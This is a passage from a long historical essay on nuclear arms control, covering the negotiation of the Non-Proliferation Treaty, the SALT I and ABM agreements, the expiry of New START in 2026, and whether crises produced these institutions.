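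A 1961 draft held by the National Security Archive contains the central bargain of the later treaty. The four countries that then had nuclear weapons would agree not to give them to other countries, and the others would agree not to accept or make them, with inspections to verify compliance. The UN General Assembly could only appeal for such an agreement. Kennedy began looking for one during the 1961 Berlin crisis, according to the National Security Archive (2019), and private talks with the Soviet Union followed in 1962.

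In March 1963, Kennedy warned of a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear security, recounts in Asterisk that the warning drew on a secret study by McNamara. McNamara thought eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Many others could follow, because the cost of acquiring nuclear weapons might fall to between a half and a fifth of its earlier level.

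China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. India's prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, publicly raised the question of guarantees for countries without nuclear weapons, and President Johnson promised them American support against nuclear blackmail. Washington had expected the test. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which led the American side of the treaty negotiations, had already been asking for non-proliferation to get higher priority, with little immediate success, according to its official history (2025).

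Three months after the test, the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, led by former deputy secretary of defense Roswell Gilpatric, warned Johnson that the world was "fast approaching a point of no return". The committee thought India and Japan might both be close to deciding to build nuclear weapons. If either did, Pakistan, Israel and Egypt would probably follow, and it would then be unrealistic to expect Germany to hold back. The committee thought this sequence could start within months.

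The committee wanted Johnson to seek a treaty without waiting for NATO to settle its nuclear plans, and to put strong pressure on important countries, including allies, to join. It also thought other countries would not go without nuclear weapons indefinitely while the superpowers kept racing each other, so it recommended a full test ban, an end to making fissile material for weapons, and cuts of perhaps 30 percent in strategic forces.

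In a memorandum quoted by the Office of the Historian, Johnson's national security adviser told him that Secretary of State Dean Rusk had "real doubts" about these recommendations. The White House kept the report out of public discussion. The report's influence is hard to trace, although Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog, suggests that few commissions have been so influential and so little known. None of the limits the report proposed on the superpowers' own weapons took effect in the 1960s, and a non-proliferation treaty was already American policy. China's test and the committee's report made the treaty more urgent in Washington, but the main obstacle remained for almost two more years.

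### The shared NATO force

The obstacle was the Multilateral Force, an American plan for a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries. Some of its American supporters believed that West Germany would eventually want its own bomb unless it had a share in such a force. American policymakers also hoped the fleet might one day become the nuclear force of a united Europe, outside the control of any existing nuclear power. Soviet officials thought West Germany would dominate it. At the end of 1964 Gromyko told Rusk that the Soviet Union would regard the creation of the force as a hostile act.

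The Soviet Union would not accept a treaty that permitted NATO's proposed multilateral nuclear force, while West Germany would not renounce nuclear weapons until the force existed. In late 1964, William Foster, the director of the U.S. arms control agency, suggested that the treaty could state either that the force would not add another independent authority able to use nuclear weapons, or that the United States would keep its veto. His colleagues did not approve either wording at the time.

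Gilpatric's committee could not agree about Germany either. Some members thought a shared force was essential, while others thought the Germans would be content with a larger role in nuclear consultation and planning. Still others wanted Washington to emphasise German reunification, which was hardly compatible with a German bomb. Consultation proved to be enough, and NATO never built the fleet. In 1966 it set up a permanent nuclear planning group that included West Germany.

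### Drafting in Geneva

Negotiators worked on the treaty in the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, which had five members from NATO, five from the Warsaw Pact and eight non-aligned countries. France refused to take its seat and China had none, so two of the five nuclear powers took no part in drafting it.

The United States presented a draft in August 1965 that would have allowed a European nuclear force. The Soviet draft, presented a month later, prohibited one. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency dates the breakthrough to between September 1966 and August 1967. The agreed wording forbids the transfer of nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. It does not mention joint planning or American bombs stationed in allied countries under American control. In August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts with the safeguards article left blank, because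 they had not yet settled how the IAEA would inspect the Euratom countries. They added the article in January 1968.

Non-aligned governments wanted the nuclear powers to give something up as well. In 1965 many of them called for a full test ban, a freeze on missiles and bombers, and an end to the production of fissile material for weapons. Both superpowers refused to make the treaty depend on any of these, and the non-aligned countries settled for a promise of negotiations. The treaty also left out India's request for protection, which the Security Council dealt with separately in 1968.

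The agency's history lists nine "problem countries" in the last months of negotiation: Australia, Brazil, West Germany, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Romania and Yugoslavia. Five of them had been on McNamara's list in 1963. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968. *Disarmament and Non-Proliferation*, from Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, records that Aiken was invited to sign first. The treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970.

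### The bargain, and who refused it

Under the treaty, a nuclear-weapon state is one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Lee and Nacht (2020) describe the treaty as an exchange between these five and everyone else. Its main articles are:

- Article I: nuclear-weapon states will not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or help other states to get them.
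- Article II: all other members will not receive, make or otherwise acquire them.
- Article III: members without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material.
- Article IV: every member may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and members will share equipment, material and knowledge.
- Article VI: all members will negotiate in good faith to end the nuclear arms race and to disarm.

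Argentina called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. The complaint was fair, because countries without the bomb had to renounce it at once and accept inspections, while Article VI's commitment to negotiate disarmament has no deadline. But if the treaty had required the five nuclear-weapon states to disarm first, almost certainly none of them would have joined.

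France and China did not join the treaty until 1992. Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa also refused to join at first, and several of them had active weapons programmes. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined. An earlier treaty would probably not have kept the number of nuclear powers at three, because France and China rejected even a treaty that recognised their weapons as legitimate and are unlikely to have accepted one that forbade them.

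### What the forecasters expected

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today: the original five, India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. In 1975, well into the decade Kennedy had worried about, six countries had them, or seven counting India, which had set off a nuclear explosion in 1974.

Of McNamara's eight candidates, only China and Israel had the bomb by 1973. South Africa later built six warheads and dismantled them in 1989. Australia, Japan, Sweden and West Germany never built any. Pakistan and North Korea built bombs but were not among the eight. Gilpatric's committee was also wrong about the timing. Israel built its bomb in 1967, before India's first nuclear test, and Japan never set off the further proliferation that the committee feared.

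Most forecasts made between 1949 and 1964 treated the further spread of nuclear weapons as inevitable, according to a survey by the scholar Moeed Yusuf that Robichaud cites. Many forecasters assumed that any country able to build a bomb would do so. The British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960 that no country with this ability had yet resisted the temptation, although Canada had already chosen not to build one. The CIA expected only one new nuclear power between 1966 and 1976, but a year after India's test it listed ten candidates. Only three countries have acquired the bomb since that test.

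The gap between the 25 nuclear-armed states once forecast and the nine that exist today does not measure what the treaty achieved. The forecast overestimated how many states able to build nuclear weapons would choose to, and it was partly a warning meant to make governments act.

### Did the treaty slow the spread of the bomb?

According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. India, Pakistan and South Africa built theirs outside the treaty, and North Korea withdrew before its first test. But this record is also what one would expect if the treaty did nothing, because governments that wanted the bomb had good reason not to join.

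Researchers have tried to separate the two explanations statistically. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports a count of 13 such studies. Six found less proliferation among treaty members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. So few countries have built the bomb that reclassifying one or two can change the result. Governments also hide their programmes, so the start and end dates are uncertain.

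*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, is the most careful attempt to measure the treaty's effect. Some countries joined because they never wanted nuclear weapons, so Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, given its other characteristics. They then matched country-years (one country in one year) inside the treaty with similar ones outside it. If two countries were about equally likely to join and only one did, a difference in their later behaviour is better evidence of the treaty's effect than a comparison of, say, Ireland with Pakistan.

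In the matched sample, the estimated probability that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for non-members of the treaty and 1.14 percent for members. Membership also made a country less likely to acquire them.

The method works only if the measured characteristics capture how much a government wanted nuclear weapons, and Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge that these characteristics cannot capture this fully. Their checks suggest that an unmeasured factor would need a large influence to reverse the finding, but a secret wish for the bomb could be such a factor. The count of weapons programmes may also be wrong, since treaty members have more reason than non-members to hide them. If some members' programmes remain undiscovered, the estimate exaggerates the treaty's effect. According to the CSIS article, the study is the most credible statistical answer so far,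 but statistics will probably never settle the question.

Sceptics attribute the small number of nuclear powers to causes other than the treaty. American allies had a nuclear guarantee that they might lose by building their own bombs, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions in the Warsaw Pact. Sanctions deterred some governments, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Most countries probably never wanted nuclear weapons much. Robichaud gives weight to all of these causes, and compares the treaty in its early years to a picket fence that signalled a boundary without stopping anyone. He thinks the norm that grew up around the treaty may have mattered more.

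Alliances explain fairly well why Australia, Japan and West Germany did not build nuclear weapons, but they do not explain Sweden, which was neutral, had seriously considered a bomb and joined the treaty instead. Pressure and the treaty also complemented each other. Gilpatric's committee recommended both, arguing that measures against particular countries were unlikely to succeed unless they supported a general prohibition. It is easier to tell an ally to give up the bomb when nearly every other country is giving it up too. The treaty probably did reduce proliferation, but largely by making it easier for powerful states to apply pressure, and we cannot tell from Fuhrmann and Lupu's figures how it would have worked without that pressure.

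### After the 2026 review conference

The treaty now has 191 members, who meet every five years to review it. Their eleventh review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 after four weeks without an agreed document, as had the previous two, in 2015 and 2022.

The main dispute at the 2026 review conference was over a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that American diplomats insisted that the text criticize Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites. Each side could accuse the other of undermining the treaty, because the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement and two nuclear-armed states had bombed facilities under international inspection.

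Countries without nuclear weapons also got little on disarmament. The five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists the deletions, which include language on no first use, on a successor to the expired New START treaty between the United States and Russia, and on keeping nuclear weapons under human control. The draft kept its support for a full test ban, although the United States tried to delete it.

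The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". The treaty's legal force has not changed, because it has no expiry date and its obligations do not depend on what a review conference agrees. No other member has followed North Korea in withdrawing. The more serious problem may be that governments still praise the treaty but do little to keep their promises, as *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) describes. The next review conference is due in 2031.

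## Why limits on strategic weapons waited until 1972

The superpowers promised in the NPT to negotiate an end to their own arms race, and both SALT I agreements of May 1972 cite that promise in their opening lines. By then almost 27 years had passed since Trinity and almost nine since the test ban. Four explanations for the delay are common, though some fit the dates better than others: the Soviet Union was too far behind to accept a freeze, nobody could count missiles without inspectors, leaders still hoped for missile defence, and domestic politics hindered agreement.

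### Parity and satellites

A freeze on weapons favours the side that is ahead. In January 1964 President Johnson proposed a verified freeze on strategic missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union, which had roughly one warhead for every six American ones, refused. The United States stopped at 1,054 ICBMs in 1967, while the Soviet Union kept building and drew level around the end of the decade. By May 1972 it had an estimated 1,618 in service or under construction, according to the Aerospace Corporation.

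Parity fits the timing of the talks, which opened in November 1969. It also gave Washington a reason to negotiate, because a ceiling might stop a Soviet build-up that the United States was not matching. But parity does not explain the ABM Treaty, because the Soviet Union was ahead in missile defence. It had a system around Moscow from 1966, when the United States had none.

Satellites explain the timing less well. They could monitor missile silos, which take a long time to build and are visible from space, without the inspectors the Soviet Union had long objected to. But American satellites first returned photographs of Soviet territory in August 1960, and the Soviet Union had its own by 1962. If satellites had been the only thing missing, agreement could have come years earlier. Officials did need time to decide how far to trust them. In July 1969 the White House set up a Verification Panel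 to study whether the United States could monitor an agreement, and it met nearly fifty times during the talks, according to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the official American record.

Satellites influenced what the agreements limited more than when they were signed, because a photograph can show a silo but not how many warheads its missile carries.

### The arithmetic of missile defence

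An anti-ballistic missile system uses radars and interceptor missiles to destroy incoming warheads. Suppose country B has 400 missiles with one warhead each, and expects a quarter of them to survive a surprise attack by country A. B could then strike back with 100 warheads, which it considers enough to deter A. If A builds a defence that stops half of the incoming warheads, only 50 would get through. For 100 to get through again, B needs 200 warheads to survive the attack, so it must start with 800, twice as many as it had.

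If A's defence stops a share *p* of incoming warheads, B must multiply its force by 1/(1 − *p*) to get as many through as before. A defence that stopped 80 percent would lead B to increase its force from 400 warheads to 2,000. B could also use the additional warheads to attack, so A has a reason to build more missiles and interceptors of its own. Both countries end up spending heavily and facing the same level of danger as when they started. A ban on missile defences would leave B at 400 warheads and save A the cost of the defence.

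A defence with a fixed number of interceptors is also most useful to a country that attacks first. If A has 100 perfect interceptors and B attacks first with all 400 missiles, 300 warheads still get through, and the defence is nearly useless. If A attacks first and leaves B with only 100 missiles, A might stop every one. B could reasonably see such a system as preparation for an attack, and in a crisis it would be tempted to launch early. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, McNamara argued to Kosygin that missile defence could start an arms race and might provoke a first strike against the country that built it. Kosygin rejected the argument, according to Wikipedia's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*.

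A ban on missile defences suits both countries only if each is willing to let the other keep its ability to retaliate. Nixon's adviser Kissinger was unwilling at first. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) summarises a memorandum of May 1969 in which Kissinger told Nixon that a ban was "probably not in our interest", because it would improve the Soviet Union's ability to hit back after an American first strike. He doubted that a president would be as resolute in a crisis if he expected greater retaliation. Three years later, Kissinger told members of Congress that the treaty removed a dangerous competition in defences and reduced the incentive to keep deploying missiles.

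Soviet thinking changed faster. When the talks opened, 29 months after Glassboro, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, was worried that missile defences were destabilising. CIA analysts noted in August 1970 that the Soviet Union had cut back its plans for defending Moscow, probably because it had realised that an attacker could saturate the system or exhaust its interceptors. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) emphasises a different motive, to avoid a race with the American systems in development. These explanations are compatible, and both date the change to the late 1960s, before which neither country had a missile defence worth bargaining over.

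### From Glassboro to Moscow

In July 1968, as governments signed the NPT, Johnson announced that the United States and the Soviet Union would begin talks on strategic weapons. On the night of 20 August Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia, and Johnson called off the opening of the talks. Nixon took office in January 1969 and spent most of the year preparing for them. Delegations met in Helsinki on 17 November 1969, fifteen months after the invasion.

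Nixon wanted to link arms control to Soviet help over Vietnam and the Middle East, but Burr judges that this achieved little. Nixon also wanted to build Safeguard, a missile defence with twelve sites. Many in Congress disliked its cost, doubted that it would work and feared an arms race. In August 1969 the Senate split evenly on funding it, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie. The vote gave Nixon something to trade but showed how weak his support was.

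In April 1970 the American delegation offered to limit each country to a single defended area around its capital. Burr suspects that Nixon and Kissinger may have expected a refusal, which would have helped them ask Congress for more sites. Instead the Soviet delegation showed interest, and Defense Secretary Melvin Laird worried that Congress would see even less reason to pay for Safeguard if it found out.

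The talks stalled from the autumn of 1970 to the following spring over what an agreement on offensive weapons should include. The Soviet side wanted to count American nuclear aircraft and missiles based in Europe. When Washington refused, Moscow pressed for a separate agreement on defences. Kissinger had already secretly told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States might consider a limited deal, which weakened the American delegation's position. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, these private contacts produced a preliminary agreement on the outline of an ABM treaty in May 1971. The delegations still had to draft it article by article. The Americans held out for sites to protect their missile fields, although Kissinger admitted privately that he had "no military rationale" for them.

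Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed both agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. Three days earlier they were still arguing about whether the Soviet Union could enlarge its silos. "You cannot put large missiles into small holes," Brezhnev said "very irritably," according to the transcript quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2010).

Politics therefore explains the fifteen-month delay and perhaps part of the deadlock that followed, but not the long wait before 1967. Parity and the change of mind about missile defence explain the date best, because both came in the last few years before the talks, whereas satellites had already been working for most of a decade. This account is thinner on the Soviet side than the American, because Burr's documents come mostly from the White House and the CIA and show what American officials believed about Soviet motives.

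### What the agreements limited

The Interim Agreement set different ceilings for the two countries.

| Missile launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs, in service or under construction | 1,054 | About 1,618 |
| On submarines, at signature | 656 | 740 |
| On submarines, maximum | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |

Any additional submarine launchers had to replace older launchers, so the maximum figures did not raise the overall total. Adding the first two rows gives 1,710 American launchers and about 2,358 Soviet ones. The Soviet ceiling was thus nearly two-fifths higher, but the agreement did not count bombers, in which the United States was well ahead, or the American weapons in Europe.

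It also left out mobile ICBMs. The Americans wanted to ban them because they are hard to count, and the Soviet side objected that neither country had any. The two delegations also could not agree on what made an ICBM "heavy". They did agree that a country modernising an existing silo could increase its dimensions by no more than 10 to 15 percent, but a silo 15 percent wider and 15 percent deeper has about 50 percent more volume.

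The ABM Treaty was much stricter. Each country could defend only its capital and one missile field, with up to 100 interceptors at each site, and the sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that together they could not form a regional defence. The treaty also banned defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles (Fredsakademiet, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*). Early-warning radars had to stand on a country's borders and face outward, because a radar in the interior could guide interceptors. In 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev cut the allowance to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow, and the United States kept one at a missile field in North Dakota, which Congress soon stopped funding.

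### Several warheads on one missile

The most important omission was the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, which lets one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. The United States first flight-tested missiles with MIRVs on 16 August 1968, four days before the invasion of Czechoslovakia, and was deploying them by June 1970.

Some American agencies wanted to ban missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads. Kissinger opposed a ban in 1969, arguing that it would leave the United States with fewer warheads to retaliate with after a Soviet attack. In 1970 each side proposed a ban that the other was bound to reject. The American version required inspectors on Soviet soil. The Soviet version banned production and deployment but allowed testing, which would have let the Soviet Union catch up on a technology it had not yet tested. A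 ban on flight tests would have been easier to check than a limit on finished weapons, and it would have been easiest to agree on before the Americans completed their own tests. The fifteen-month postponement of the arms talks used up much of that time.

MIRVs also made a first strike look more rewarding. In a simple example, each country has 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker could use its whole force and destroy only 50 silos. With three, it could attack all 100 silos using 67 missiles and keep 33 in reserve.

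The agreement counted launchers, so it did nothing to stop this. By 1975 the United States had put three warheads on each of 550 ICBMs, which raised its ICBM warheads from 1,054 to 2,154 without adding a silo. It was also refitting most of its missile submarines to carry nearly 5,000 warheads on 496 launchers, about ten on each. The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in the mid-1970s, and its 308 heaviest missiles could eventually carry ten warheads each. Norris and Kristensen estimate that the whole Soviet stockpile grew from 14,478 in 1972 to about 23,000 in 1977, when the Interim Agreement's five-year term ended. The American total fell slightly over those years, but only because the United States retired more older, mostly shorter-range weapons than it added strategic warheads.

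### Did SALT steady the rivalry or record existing plans?

There is a strong case that the Interim Agreement merely ratified what the United States already intended to do, but the case is weaker for the Soviet Union. The United States had no ICBMs under construction and had not added missile launchers since 1967, and the agreement left it free to carry out its planned MIRV programme. The Soviet Union could finish every silo it had begun but could not start new ones. This may have been a real constraint on a country that had been adding silos so quickly, though without Soviet planning documents nobody can say how many more it wanted.

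The ABM Treaty changed more. Nixon had planned twelve sites and ended up with one. Congress might never have paid for the others, and the Soviet Union had already scaled back around Moscow, but later leaders could have reversed those decisions, and the treaty made reversal slower and more public. It also set up a Standing Consultative Commission where each government could question the other's conduct. According to the commentary published with the treaty text, in every case the United States raised, the Soviet activity stopped or further information settled the matter. That is too generous, because in 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, and in 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted that it violated the treaty.

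After agreeing not to build missile defences, both countries deployed thousands of MIRVs, which had been justified largely as a way to get past such defences. This counted against Kissinger's prediction that limits on defence would reduce the incentive to build offensive weapons. A race in defences might have driven the numbers higher still, as the arithmetic suggests. The treaty probably did make the rivalry more stable, since neither side had to fear that the other's defences could absorb its retaliation. But it did not shrink the arsenals, and it changed little for American war planners, since the Air Force still planned massive strikes against the Moscow system at the start of any nuclear war.

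### How long the limits lasted

On 9 May 1972 the American delegation declared that the United States would have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty if the two countries did not reach a fuller agreement on offensive weapons within five years. They missed that deadline. Brezhnev and President Carter did not sign SALT II until June 1979, and Carter withdrew it from Senate consideration after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both countries still observed its limits until 1986, and the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty.

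Opponents of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in Washington tried to reinterpret it before the United States withdrew. President Reagan's lawyers argued that it allowed testing of the space-based defences he wanted, a reading that the American negotiators of 1972 disputed and the Clinton administration dropped. President George W. Bush then argued that the treaty was a relic that prevented the United States from defending itself against countries such as North Korea and Iraq. He gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001 (Atomic Archive, *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*), and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002 (Arms Control Association, *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*). The treaty had lasted almost thirty years, slightly longer than the time between the first nuclear weapons and its signing.

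Limits on offensive weapons became stricter before they disappeared. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that Washington and Moscow accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles before applying them to long-range ones, where the stakes were higher. New START, signed in 2010, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers and provided for inspections. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and in February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) overstates the record in calling this the end of more than five decades of binding limits. From October 1977, when the Interim Agreement's term ended, until December 1994, when the first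 START treaty entered into force, the ceilings on strategic offensive weapons depended on voluntary restraint.

Putin had offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump ignored the offer. American officials want any new treaty to include China. Russia answers that it should then also cover Britain and France, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). In late September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times'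 *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

China is now in much the same position as the Soviet Union in 1964. It has a little over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, including retired ones. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* says this gap gives Beijing less incentive to accept limits. Forecasts put the Chinese arsenal at about 1,000 warheads by 2030, a quarter of the roughly 4,000 that the United States and Russia each keep in their active stockpiles.

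## Comparing the cases: did crises produce the institutions?

The hotline agreement came eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, while SALT I came nearly ten years after it. Citing only one of these cases can make the claim that crises produce arms control look obvious or false. A fairer test also includes crises that led to no agreement and agreements reached without a crisis.

### Sorting the cases

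An acute crisis here means a confrontation between governments, at least one of them nuclear-armed, that gave leaders reason to fear war between the great powers. The comparison covers five: the Berlin blockade of 1948–49, the Korean War, the Suez crisis of 1956, the second Berlin crisis of 1958–61 and the Cuban missile crisis. It leaves out China's first bomb test and the fallout from Castle Bravo, which alarmed governments but did not bring them close to war.

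A crisis counts as having led to an institution if governments signed the agreement within eighteen months of the end of the crisis, and if records show that the crisis changed what at least one government proposed or accepted. An agreement that meets neither condition belongs with the institutions that arose without an acute crisis. If it meets only one, or the records conflict, the case is mixed.

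| Group | Case | Nearest agreement or crisis | If the limit is one year | If the limit is five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis followed by an institution | Cuba, 1962, and the hotline | Signed 8 months later | No change | No change |
| Crisis without one | Berlin, 1948–49 | IAEA Statute, 7.5 years later | No change | No change |
| Crisis without one | Korea, 1950–53 | IAEA Statute, 3.2 years later | No change | Date now fits |
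| Crisis without one | Suez, 1956 | Hotline, 6.6 years later | No change | No change |
| Crisis without one | Berlin, 1958–61 | Hotline, 20 months later; test ban, 21 months later | No change | Date now fits |
| Institution without an acute crisis | IAEA Statute, 1956 | Korea, 3.2 years earlier | No change | Date now fits |
| Institution without an acute crisis | SALT I, 1972 | Cuba, 9.6 years earlier | No change | No change |
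| Mixed | Test ban, 1963 | Cuba, 9 months earlier | No change | Berlin's date also fits |
| Mixed | NPT, 1968 | Cuba, 5.7 years earlier | No change | No change |

The test ban meets the condition on dates, but the historical evidence on its causes is divided. The NPT doesn't meet the condition on dates, but it is still a mixed case because Kennedy began looking for a nonproliferation agreement during the Berlin crisis of 1961, and China's nuclear test in 1964 made the need for one more urgent.

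A limit of one year changes nothing, but a limit of two years adds the second Berlin crisis, if that crisis ended with the standoff between American and Soviet tanks in October 1961. A limit of five years also links the Korean War to the IAEA. The test moratorium began almost exactly two years after Suez, but it does not count because it was never binding.

Eighteen months is an arbitrary limit, but a much longer one would make the test almost worthless. Between the end of the Berlin blockade and the signing of SALT I, about 80 percent of days fell within five years after the end of one of these crises, so an agreement signed on a random day would probably have counted as following a crisis. With a limit of eighteen months, the figure is about 30 percent.

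A crisis can come shortly before an institution without having produced it. The IAEA's Statute entered into force less than nine months after the Suez crisis, but governments had signed it three days before the fighting began. The Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, which could also count as an acute crisis on a generous reading, ended thirteen months before governments signed the NPT. But Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, dates the superpowers' main compromise on the treaty to the second half of 1966.

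By this rule, one crisis in five clearly led to an institution. Confrontations also set arms control back at least three times, over the U-2 in 1960, Berlin in 1961 and Czechoslovakia in 1968.

### Did the Berlin crisis lead to nothing?

Cameron's history suggests that the table understates what the second Berlin crisis contributed. He follows the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who thinks the Soviet Union put pressure on West Berlin largely because it feared a nuclear-armed West Germany. By mid-1961 Kennedy was increasingly considering a trade in which Moscow would guarantee Western rights in Berlin and West Germany would give up any nuclear ambitions, but he was unwilling to confront the West German government about it.

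After the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev concluded that confrontation had failed. The test ban then offered a way to limit West Germany's nuclear options without singling it out, since any country that signed would find it much harder to develop a bomb. On this account, both governments learned from the Berlin crisis what they needed to settle and became more willing to settle it because of the Cuban crisis. This explains the treaty's purpose better than its timing, because Khrushchev kept rejecting a partial ban for more than six months after Cuba.

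Cameron attributes the later agreements to pressures that built up over years. He thinks evidence of India moving towards a bomb finally persuaded both superpowers to compromise on the NPT. For SALT I, he emphasises the American reaction against the Vietnam War, which made new weapons programmes hard to get through Congress. By late 1970 Nixon had little progress to show on Vietnam or China and needed a success, so the White House sped up the arms talks.

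Cameron calls this domestic reaction a crisis of legitimacy. If it counts as a crisis, SALT I also came out of one, and almost any agreement could be said to have done so. The narrower term "nuclear crisis" has a similar problem. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) points out that scholars apply it to events as different as the Berlin confrontations, the war in Angola and a 1970 dispute over a submarine base at Cienfuegos in Cuba.

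### Learning, experts and focusing events

The best-known theory of how governments came to control nuclear weapons is that they learned to. Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, argued that no general set of rules governed the superpowers' rivalry, but that some rules constrained them on particular issues. He found different degrees of learning in five areas: the destructive power of the weapons, problems of control, proliferation, the stability of the arms race, and the structure of deterrent forces. Learning could lead to rules, and the superpowers could learn more by living under them.

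If Nye is right, agreements should come one issue at a time, as both governments reach similar views, and a crisis is only one way their views can become similar. The hotline fits this account because both sides had just experienced how slowly messages travelled in a crisis. The ABM Treaty fits it even better because Soviet officials came to share McNamara's worry about missile defence between 1967 and 1969 without a superpower crisis over the subject.

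It is easy to argue in a circle with this theory, by inferring from a treaty that governments learned something and then using that learning to explain the treaty. Evidence that beliefs changed before the agreement avoids this problem. Such evidence exists for missile defence, but it is thin for the test ban, particularly on the Soviet side.

Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, summarises his 2012 review of the concept of nuclear learning. He separates factual learning, about what nuclear weapons do, from inferential learning, about what policies those facts call for. One government may conclude that neither side should have a reason to strike first, while another concludes from the same facts that it needs more weapons than its rival. Knopf therefore expects stability only where governments draw similar conclusions. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States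 and the Soviet Union drew similar conclusions about communications, but not about how many weapons they needed.

The political scientist Emanuel Adler put more weight on experts. He argued that they had prepared the ideas behind arms control before leaders wanted them. If so, the main ideas should appear in print well before the treaties, and leaders should later adopt them. *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of the American academic journal Daedalus, came out two years before the missile crisis. Jerome Wiesner, who soon became Kennedy's science adviser, wrote the foreword. In the same issue, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that military cooperation with potential enemies might improve a country's own military position (Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*). The idea was unusual at the time, and both SALT I agreements depended on it.

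The theory fits SALT I and the Geneva conference of 1958 well. It fits 1946 less well, when experts produced the Acheson–Lilienthal report but governments agreed on nothing. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, mentions that report and the atomic scientists' failed proposal for a world government as possible objections to the idea that experts have influence. He replies that experts who support what policymakers already believe are influential too. That may be true, but it means experts matter most when leaders are already inclined to listen. The Gilpatric committee's report is consistent with this, because the part that succeeded was the treaty Johnson's administration already favoured.

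Researchers who study domestic policy use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, harmful event that draws attention to a neglected problem. Some AI incidents may also fit this description. A focusing event gives advocates a short time to get a solution adopted. The theory predicts quick action if a workable proposal and enough political support already exist, and otherwise a burst of attention that fades. The hotline is the clearest nuclear example of quick action.

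Castle Bravo fits the theory less well. The accident put nuclear testing on the international agenda within weeks, but the moratorium came more than four and a half years later. Public concern did not fade in the meantime, partly because new tests and protests kept renewing it. The theory is also built on domestic policy, so it doesn't account for arms control's need for an event to prompt two rival governments to act at about the same time.

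Knopf studied the American campaigns against nuclear testing in the 1950s and early 1960s, against missile defence in the late 1960s, and for a freeze on nuclear weapons in the 1980s. He found that protest could push governments into negotiating. Eisenhower was not naturally drawn to a halt in testing, but American and foreign protest led his administration to give it priority in arms talks. Once serious negotiations began, protesters had little influence over the terms, though they could matter again when a treaty needed the Senate's approval.

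### Proposals that already existed

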